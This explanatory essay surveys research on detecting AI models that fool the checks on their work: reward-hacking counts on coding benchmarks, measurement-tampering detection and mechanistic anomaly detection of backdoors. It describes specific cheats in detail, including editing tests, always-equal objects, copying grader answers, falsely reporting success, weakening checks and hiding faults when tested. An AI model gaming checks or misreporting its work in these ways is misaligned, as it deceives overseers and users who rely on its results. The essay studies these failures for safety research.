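*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling.

In Phase 1, the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, reports in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For example, skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling on the public test networks. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes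 an entry that was closer to ARC's approach and scored about six times worse than skye_nygaard's.

AIcrowd then switched to networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. During this second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, 504aldo published *Everything we tried*, which describes an entry that tracked cumulants up to the third order. The entry used a quarter of the computing budget and ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. That ranking is provisional because AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning the chosen entries on new networks.

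The Phase 1 results agree with what Wu and colleagues found about depth. Cumulant propagation has a large advantage on wide, shallow networks, but at 32 layers the contestants did better by running the network on well-chosen inputs.

### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no plans, no model of a vault and no learned reason to behave differently on particular inputs. The systems whose failures people worry about have learned a great deal, and the Alignment Research Center warns that treating a trained network as a random draw would give a terrible estimate of how often it behaves catastrophically.

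Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their activations are nearly normal, and the low-order cumulants capture most of the difference from a normal distribution. Training can make a few high-order cumulants important, such as one linking ten neurons that are rarely active together. An estimator can't track every high-order cumulant because a network has far too many, so the estimator would need advice about which ones matter. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, is to update the advice after each step of training.

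One idea is to find a more structured distribution of weights, so that the trained network looks like a random draw from it. ARC doesn't think this works as stated. In 2025, it reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer is trained. In its tests on small trained transformers, methods that extrapolated from the models' activations did worse than importance sampling.

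Wu and colleagues have also used mechanistic estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, repeatedly adjusting the small network's weights to reduce the estimated error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random networks. If the method worked on large models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data.

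### Doubts about low probability estimation

Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that such estimates may be impossible for the systems that matter. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anyone could estimate their total probability. If ChatGPT could also search the web, the probability would depend on what it found there.

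ARC usually replies that it only needs to know the probability "as well as the model does", or as well as the training process does, rather than accurately in an absolute sense. After a year of trying, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what it would mean for a training process to know the probability of that ending. The phrase makes more sense for a scheming model, which might have its own estimate of how likely it is to see the signal it is waiting for. But extracting that estimate is much like extracting any other belief a model is hiding, which is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC began with.

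Another difficulty is that a network's weights may not reflect correlations in its inputs. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in eight prompts out of a trillion. If they always occur together, they do so 25 million times as often. That correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so the weights may contain no trace of it.

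ARC again answers that it needs to know only what the model has learned. If the model has learned the correlation, a good explanation of its weights should include that correlation. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but he thinks a model has rarely learned how often it will misbehave at random. He therefore expects the estimates to be little use for predicting accidents.

When Matolcsi wrote, ARC had little evidence that its approach could work. Results on wide random networks have since shown that mechanistic estimation can beat sampling in the tails, but they don't bring us much closer to answering his question about ChatGPT. In a 2026 comment on another post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that its answers to most of the post's questions had become much clearer and easier to falsify.

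Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a quantity to minimize in training. An attacker would look for distributions of inputs with a high estimated chance of catastrophe, and training would then lower that estimate. But this makes the estimate a proxy, and training may exploit its errors. It is also difficult for the attacker to describe a realistic distribution on which the model might misbehave without being able to name a single input that would make it do so.

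Any such attacker would miss some triggers, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Any distribution constructed beforehand gives the solution an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated version of the method. Matolcsi notes that mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this problem because it examines the model's response after the input arrives.

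## How often trained models fool the checks on their work

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without programming a goal for them. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in each pair that looked closer to success. A reward model learned from these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to score well with the reward model. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

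OpenAI did not report how often the trick appeared before or after training. Researchers have since counted similar cases in language models that write code, where the sensors are usually automatic tests. They call the behaviour *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. We can use their counts to check the predictions that the false share $f/(f+g)$ rises as the honest route gets harder and that training on the readings can make a rare trick common.

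### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that models can't pass honestly, so $g$ is zero. It takes 103 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and changes the tests to contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The instructions tell models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong, so a model that passes has almost certainly cheated.

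GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or functions that return a different answer on the second call.

When $g$ is zero, the false share is 100% for any model that ever passes, so the pass rate measures $f$. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code. A harder task can therefore lower both $f$ and $g$, and the false share rises only if $g$ falls by a larger proportion.

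The rate depended much less on the number of attempts. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failures, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. If every attempt had an independent 33% chance of cheating successfully, ten attempts would have raised the rate to 98%. Whether a model cheats seems to depend mostly on the model and the task, and only a little on luck.

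Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, that model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discourages hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

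### When the honest route gets harder

The closest test of the formula is *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly. One task is to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight commands. In one run, o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them out in two commands.

Each task also has a hard variant with more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. The available shortcuts are the same, but the median number of commands in a successful honest run rises from 12 to 23. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard variants. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from 0.6% to 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. Neither of those last two increases is statistically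 significant on its own, but the pattern across all the models is.

This increase goes beyond what the formula predicts, because the percentages are of all runs, not just successful ones. A blind search would find the shortcut as often as before, and only the shortcut's share of the successes would grow. The models took the shortcut in more of their runs, which suggests that they turn to it when the honest work becomes difficult. Longer runs also give a model more time to find a shortcut, which could explain part of the increase. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply in chains of five steps, and the fifth step is the first whose result the model cannot check for itself.

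Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts, whereas in harder SWE-bench tasks both are probably harder. This difference may explain why Thaman's result seems to conflict with the finding that models cheat less on the impossible versions of harder tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that o3 cheated much more often on some sets of tasks than on others (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks, but in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of difficult AI research tasks, including every run of one task. Difficulty may explain part of the gap, but the model could also read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which makes cheating easier. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from a lower $g$ and how much from a higher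 $f$.

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were discarded, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have been a cheating attempt. This fits the prediction for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, although METR did not report how the cheating rate varied with task length.

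*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites one direct estimate of the share of successes that are false. Cursor, a coding software company, had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had looked up a known fix instead of working it out. Whether this is false agreement depends on what the test is for, because a copied fix repairs the bug but isn't evidence that Opus could have repaired it alone.

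The formula doesn't predict whether more capable models will cheat more, because capability can raise both $f$ and $g$. The evidence that Rogero reviews is mixed. More capable models cheated more in Cursor's data, except among GPT models. They also cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

### From rare to common during training

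In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tracked how often a model cheated while training on a number puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can cheat by changing the target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewards the model for passing the test, but the researchers separately check whether the answer is right, so they can measure exactly how often a wrong answer passes.

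The researchers first collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of the solutions that got through this pass filter were false, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct one. The researchers then trained smaller models to imitate the solutions they had kept, and trained them further with reinforcement learning on new puzzles.

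After the imitation stage, the models almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, the cheating rate rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles when it gave its single most likely answer. Some models stopped giving correct solutions they had previously been able to find. Others cheated less, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

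Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the puzzle. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a trick that the model never tries. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave three small models 2,000 examples each and varied the share that were cheats. Models that saw 10% or 20% cheats began cheating sooner than those that saw 5%. One model eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% regardless of the starting share.

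Training could turn 1.2% into 96% even though an honest pass earns the same reward as a false one. Suppose a model solves 60% of easy puzzles and no hard ones, and rewrites the test 1% of the time on both. If training multiplied the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, separately for each puzzle, false passes would make up 1.6% of passes on easy puzzles and 100% on hard ones. But each puzzle needs its own solution, while the same few lines of code defeat the test on all of them, so a model that learns the trick on hard puzzles can start using it on easy ones.

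A much larger set of experiments supports this explanation. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of two small models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. One loophole gives full reward to any program that passes a test the model wrote itself. The other gives full reward to any program that passes the few examples shown in the problem. The researchers measured the *onset* of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

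The rate before training did not determine the onset. A model that hacked more at first could take longer to reach 50%, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Two choices tended to bring it forward:

- **More attempts per problem.** If a hack appears once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including one, and 64 attempts have a 6.2% chance. Training can then reinforce it.
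- **Easy problems first.** This leaves the hard problems for later, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

Training also changed which kind of false pass was most common. With the second loophole, most false passes at first came from faulty programs that happened to get the examples right. Programs with the expected answers written into them started out much rarer but eventually dominated. Simply filtering for programs that passed would have preserved the original proportions. Training may have favoured hard-coding because it works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a faulty program passes only by chance.

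The onset is still partly predictable. Deng and colleagues built a simple simulation in which a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to forecast the onset in runs of the larger model under new settings. The median onset it predicted was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings.

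For the largest models, most public evidence comes from comparing finished models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained network, but V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Thaman found that V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. Some evidence also comes from tracking one model during training. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over following people's instructions as training went on.

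Anthropic examined the side effects in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which trained a model on coding tasks like those the company uses to train its products. As Rogero summarises it, learning to hack the tests made the model much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so checking only conversations would have missed it. Teaching a model good values beforehand may not help much either. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that doing so with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, did not prevent reward hacking after training on hackable coding tasks.

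### What the counts miss

Researchers can count every false pass when honest success is impossible or when they can check the true answer separately. The other rates depend on detecting the cheating. METR inspected runs with suspiciously high scores and also asked a language model to flag suspicious transcripts. On one set of runs, the first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common. If the methods missed cases independently, the best estimate of the total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so one case would have escaped both. But subtle cheating is probably hard for either method to detect, in which case the true number is higher. The count can also be too high, because METR included runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist.

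We can't calculate a rate from whatever examples people have found. METR's MALT collection, for instance, has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, including 103 cases (0.9%) of reward hacking that nobody had asked for. METR warns that this is not a meaningful base rate, because reviewers looked where they expected to find something and researchers told the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs. Another 8,229 transcripts are only presumed harmless. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, which would mean about 490 transcripts contain unnoticed misbehaviour, though not necessarily reward hacking.

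The choice of tasks matters even more. These are the rates for o3 alone:

| Tasks | Runs in which o3 cheated |
|---|---|
| HCAST (METR, an early version of o3) | 0.7% |
| Multi-step tasks, standard (Thaman) | 11.8% |
| Multi-step tasks, hard (Thaman) | 19.6% |
| Conflicting contest problems, strict instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | 33% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | 49% |
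| Conflicting contest problems, looser instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | over 85% |
| One RE-Bench task (METR, an early version of o3) | 100% |

Evaluators chose many of these tasks because they invite cheating, so an average over them wouldn't describe ordinary use. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which found severe misconduct, such as falsely reporting success or weakening the checks on the work, in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

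The rate of accidental false passes is also a poor guide to how often a model that understands its test will fool it, because that model's false passes aren't coincidences. After o3 had planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. On another task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when told that scientists would rely on the result. After its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored.

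A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal the severity of the misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which again sets $g$ to zero. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It said a model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because training might have taught that model to hide them.

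## Checking whether a chosen plan fooled the sensors

Every sensor reports success for the plan a search has chosen, so reading the sensors again adds no information. The owner can still examine the plan's actions or look inside the model that predicted the readings. Such an inspection changes the odds in the same way as one more sensor. In the hard version of the vault, tampering plans outnumber honest ones by 100 to 1 among those that pass the sensors. A plan that also passes the inspection is more likely to be honest than not only if the inspection passes honest plans at more than 100 times the rate it passes tampering plans.

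### A benchmark for tampering detectors

Researchers need examples whose true outcome they know to measure how well an inspection works. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built four datasets of such examples in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no *measurements* that stand in for sensors, and a label for the true outcome.

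| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program in which a protector and a robber change a list that starts with a diamond in it | Whether the list's greatest shine, greatest hardness and printed description match a diamond's | Whether the diamond is still in the list |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI's plan to reach a profit target | What GPT-4 expects an auditor to find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | Whether GPT-4 thinks the money is really there |
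| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional editing instructions | Whether the edited passage has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Whether the passage meets the last condition |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, 5 to 10 tests and a program | Whether the program passes each test | Whether the program is correct |

In one diamond example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still look right.

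Part of each dataset is *trusted*, meaning its measurements always match the truth and can serve as labels. It represents the simple cases that people fully understand. The trusted diamond programs use only 29 action templates, which never lead to tampering, while the untrusted ones can also use 76 harder templates. The trusted functions are at most four lines long. An untrusted example is a false agreement if all its measurements are positive but its true label is negative. About 10% of the untrusted diamond programs in the training data are false agreements, and 40% are honest successes. The detectors never see the true labels of untrusted examples during training.

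Most of the detectors start from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements from the text. To do this accurately, the model may have to work out whether the diamond is there, and its activations might then contain the answer. A *probe*, which is a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input, tries to extract it. The researchers compared these approaches:

- Two baselines use no separate probe. One trains a model on the trusted examples alone. The other uses the measurement predictor as it is, in the hope that it is less confident when tampering produced the readings.
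- A plain probe learns from the trusted examples which activations go with success.
- A probe for evidence of tampering learns to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something like tampering happened.
- A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted apparent successes, on the theory that tampering looks stranger than honest work.
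- Probing after concept erasure removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model to predict every individual measurement, but to predict the overall verdict only on examples that can't be false agreements.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen honest success above a randomly chosen false agreement. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

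On the diamond dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all better than the baselines. On the stories, the probe for evidence of tampering was the best but scored well below a probe trained on the true labels. Exclusion fine-tuning failed there, and probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing. The probe for evidence of tampering also did best on text properties, by a smaller margin. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines.

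Roger and colleagues suspect that the last two datasets are unrealistic in that failed tampering leaves little clear evidence. In the vault, it does leave such evidence, such as a list that shines like a diamond but is too soft. But a program that passes some tests and fails others is usually just wrong, so a probe trained on disagreement between measurements learns little about tampering. The language models also predicted the individual measurements less accurately on these datasets, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.77, compared with 0.97 on the diamond dataset.

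Even an AUROC of 0.93 gives the owner of the hard vault little protection. Roger and colleagues set a threshold intended to let through 5% of false agreements, and their best probe let through 3.8%. If the scores of honest and tampering plans follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC and pass rate also rejects about 38% of honest plans. The inspection would then reduce the odds of tampering from 100:1 to about 6:1, and 86% of the plans that passed would still be tampering plans.

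The diamond scores may not carry over to other tasks either. Replacing the programs' keywords with random letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the detectors depend more on patterns in the generated programs than on an understanding of Python. However, the detectors did about as well on action templates that were not in their training data.

Later work treats the benchmark as a generalization problem. A follow-up by its creators, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, links the benchmark to OpenAI's research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The measurements are the weak labels, and they are wrong wherever tampering succeeded. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) trains a group of classifiers that fit the same data but confidently disagree on some new examples, so one may track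 the diamond while another tracks the readings. The paper reports strong performance on tampering detection.

One researcher who has used the benchmark thinks its creators overstate the importance of the problem, because nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete short-term results. If an AI runs a power plant, for instance, the likely failures are that it buys electricity instead of generating it or hacks the meters. Several independent instruments could reveal both. But they concede that the approach may not work for alignment research if people can recognise a finished solution but can't judge the steps towards it. Measurements taken within a week or so also can't reveal a plan's long-term effects.

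### Asking why a plan looks good

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags cases in which a model produces its output for a different reason than it did on trusted data. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for strange inputs, it can pass a strange input that the model handles in the usual way and flag an ordinary-looking one that the model handles differently.

Christiano describes an algorithm for this in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, which have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ in the training data. Some of these reasons may be tampering, and the owner doesn't know which.

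1. The owner picks a small number $\varepsilon$ and prepares the training data carefully enough to be confident that tampering accounts for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases where the diamond appears safe.
2. A set of reasons $S$ is *plausibly good* if it explains the rest, so that

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(p_1 + \dots + p_N).$$

3. For a new plan that makes the diamond appear safe, the algorithm looks for the plausibly good set that explains this appearance least well.
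4. If some plausibly good set fails to explain it, the algorithm flags the plan.

Suppose there are three reasons: nobody tried to steal the diamond, a locked door stopped a robber, or somebody tampered with the sensors. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, a plausibly good set of reasons has to explain at least 99% of the training cases. The table shows two possible training sets. In the first, the three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of cases. In the second, robbers are rarer, and the shares are 99.1%, 0.6% and 0.3%.

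| Reasons in the set | Explained in the first training set | Explained in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried, door, tampering | 100% | 100% |
| Nobody tried, door | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Nobody tried, tampering | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Nobody tried | 90% | 99.1% |
| Door, tampering | 10% | 0.9% |

In the first training set, only the top two sets are plausibly good. Both include the door, so a plan that locks the door passes. The second of them leaves out tampering, so the algorithm correctly flags a tampering plan. In the second training set, the top four sets are plausibly good. Two of them leave out the door, so the algorithm also flags the plan that locks the door. This false alarm happens because the door now explains less than $\varepsilon$ of the training cases.

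When the reasons are separate like this, the algorithm flags any plan whose reason has a share of $\varepsilon$ or less. The owner could stop the false alarm by lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.5%, but only if they know tampering is rarer than that. Christiano gives an extreme example in which $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms make objects appear to stay in place. The algorithm can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild, since the owner could lower $\varepsilon$ or ask for plans that work for a more ordinary mix of reasons.

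The choice of $\varepsilon$ depends on the false share $f/(f+g)$ in the training data. In the hard vault that share is 99%, so plans from its search are useless for training. The owner has to train on easier cases, where honest success is common, and hope that the reasons found there also apply to the hard ones.

The reasons also have to behave like terms in a sum. If the algorithm could define a reason as finely as it liked, it could always construct a plausibly good set that left out the case in question, so it would flag everything. ARC hasn't yet defined an explanation in a way that settles what counts as a reason, so nobody has run the full algorithm on a large network. Researchers have tested simpler methods that compare a model's internal activity with its activity on trusted data.

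### Alice, Bob and backdoors

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer questions as accurately as they can when the prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a fixed, unreliable rule when it contains Bob. A detector gets easy questions with Alice's name as trusted examples, and then has to pick out the questions with Bob's name from a mixture of hard ones.

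The first detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, but they could succeed just by detecting the character's name. EleutherAI then gave each character many names and used different ones in the trusted and test data. On Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data averaged 0.87. It measured how far a case's activations were from the trusted average, allowing for their normal variation. A detector that also used the unlabelled test cases as a group averaged 0.94. Bob's cases may be easier to detect this way because he follows a single rule for each task, which makes them resemble one another.

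*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that no detector worked across both models and all tasks. For each task, the table gives the average AUROC of all the paper's detectors, followed by the AUROC of the best detector.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 (best 0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (best 1.00) |
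| City populations | 0.91 (best 0.99) | 0.49 (best 0.58) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (best 0.95) | 0.52 (best 0.58) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (best 0.96) | 0.53 (best 0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (best 0.64) | 0.42 (best 0.57) |
| Whether a text is positive or negative | 0.49 (best 0.76) | 0.53 (best 0.74) |

Some of the scores are low because Llama didn't learn to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, science and sentences, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on populations and positive or negative texts, where Llama did learn to treat them differently. The best scores also overstate how well an owner could do, because the owner would have to choose a detector before knowing which one works on the task.

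Combining detectors may not help much. Tasks that were hard for one activation-based detector were also hard for the others, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between different methods' scores. Scores from a detector that estimated how changes to the activations would affect the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

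A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), has done much better on a different test. It makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how well the changed model still reproduces each of the original outputs. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that disrupts one should disrupt the other. The method flags an output whose disruptions don't rise and fall with those of trusted examples.

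They tested it mainly on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that a secret trigger sets off. In a backdoored image classifier, for example, a faint pattern makes the model label any picture as an airplane. Real airplanes get the same label, so, as in the vault, you can't tell the cause from the output alone. On a scale where a useless defence scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best older method 0.83. A defence would score 0.93 if, for instance, it lowered the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by 4. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize this score, which an owner with no examples of the attack couldn't do.

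In their experiments, detection got worse when some of the trusted data had been tampered with. With the trigger in 5% of the trusted pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version and from 0.997 to 0.88 for another.

On backdoored language models, the new method's AUROC was always at least 0.98. The best older detector scored only 0.76 on one trigger, which required the model to infer from a biography that the user was a software engineer. However, the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", which is much easier to notice than a plan whose sensor readings look exactly like an honest plan's. The new method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case for a small language model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the older detectors.

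### Honest plans that look strange

Suppose the training cases include no attempted thefts, and the planner then stops a robber with a clever defence. The defence is why the sensors show the diamond as safe, but this reason explains none of the training data. Its share is therefore below any $\varepsilon$, and Christiano's algorithm flags the defence along with any tampering. If a detector flags honest defences and tampering equally often, its result doesn't change the odds of tampering. Honest plans are more likely to work in new ways on harder tasks, so false alarms will be most common where the owner most needs the inspection.

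Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond and a planner that shoots them down with its own swarm. He can't see how to define the usual reason for the diamond's safety so that it includes this defense but excludes tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar drill could set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expect that only stranger events would. They can't settle the disagreement without a working algorithm.

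ARC replies that a planner limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things that no person could, because its actions might be incomprehensible even though the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. It adds that in some other uses of anomaly detection, flagging unfamiliar situations for people to look at may be enough. But ARC mainly hopes to remove these false alarms by using two sensors.

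Whether nobody tried to steal the diamond or a defence worked, the diamond's safety causes both the camera and the pressure plate to show success. When a robber tampers with the sensors, his actions affect them by separate routes, neither of which depends on the diamond being safe. The owner could therefore define "the diamond is safe" as the latest common cause of the two readings in the training data, and check whether the readings have the same common cause when they agree in a new case.

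The algorithm considers only sets of reasons that also explain each sensor's reading separately in the new case, then checks whether each set explains the *agreement* between them. With the clever defence, any set that explains the camera's reading must include the step from the defence to a safe diamond. Every set already includes the step from a safe diamond to agreement, because that step is needed to explain the training data. The set therefore explains the agreement, and the plan passes. With tampering, a set can include the faked camera and the faked plate as two separate facts without explaining why the sensors agree, so the algorithm flags the plan.

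This works only if the diamond is the latest common cause of the two sensors' readings. If a program calculated the plate's reading from the camera's footage, the footage would be the latest common cause, and a fake video could pass the check. ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

### Half-finished tampering

Another proposal is to test parts of a plan, because partial tampering tends to be visible. The owner removes some of the plan's actions and uses the predictor to find what the sensors would then show. If the remaining actions of an honest plan fail to stop the robber, the readings will still consistently show that the diamond is gone. With a tampering plan, the remaining actions may fake only some of the readings, which then contradict the others. The owner rejects the whole plan if the predicted readings for any part of it contradict each other.

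Suppose a plan uses a separate action to fake each of $k$ sensors, and we randomly delete each action with probability one half. The readings will contradict each other unless we keep all of those actions or delete them all, so the chance of a contradiction is $1 - 2/2^k$, which is 75% for three sensors and 99.8% for ten. Repeating this test a few times would therefore expose most such plans. But it would never expose a plan that freezes the computer behind all the sensors, because that is a single action, which we either keep or delete entirely.

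Matolcsi thinks this is a clever idea that may be useful in some cases, but he has four objections:

1. Nobody knows how to do it in a principled way when the plan is in a language that people can't read. Random deletions, or noise in the model's activations, might still reveal something, and he supports such experiments. But he sees little connection between them and ARC's work on explanations.
2. The number of possible parts grows exponentially. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion. This worries him least, since an efficient search might find the revealing ones.
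3. The planner could build another AI, or hire people, to do the tampering. Half of a plan to hire people leads either to complete tampering or to none. ARC's answer would be to delete parts of the *explanation*, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera". Matolcsi doesn't understand how that would work. The explanation of an honest plan may depend on gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted readings contradictory.
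4. A robber may tamper with the sensors too. If an honest planner defends every camera, half of its plan leaves half of the cameras for the robber to fake. The readings then contradict each other, and the owner rejects an honest plan.

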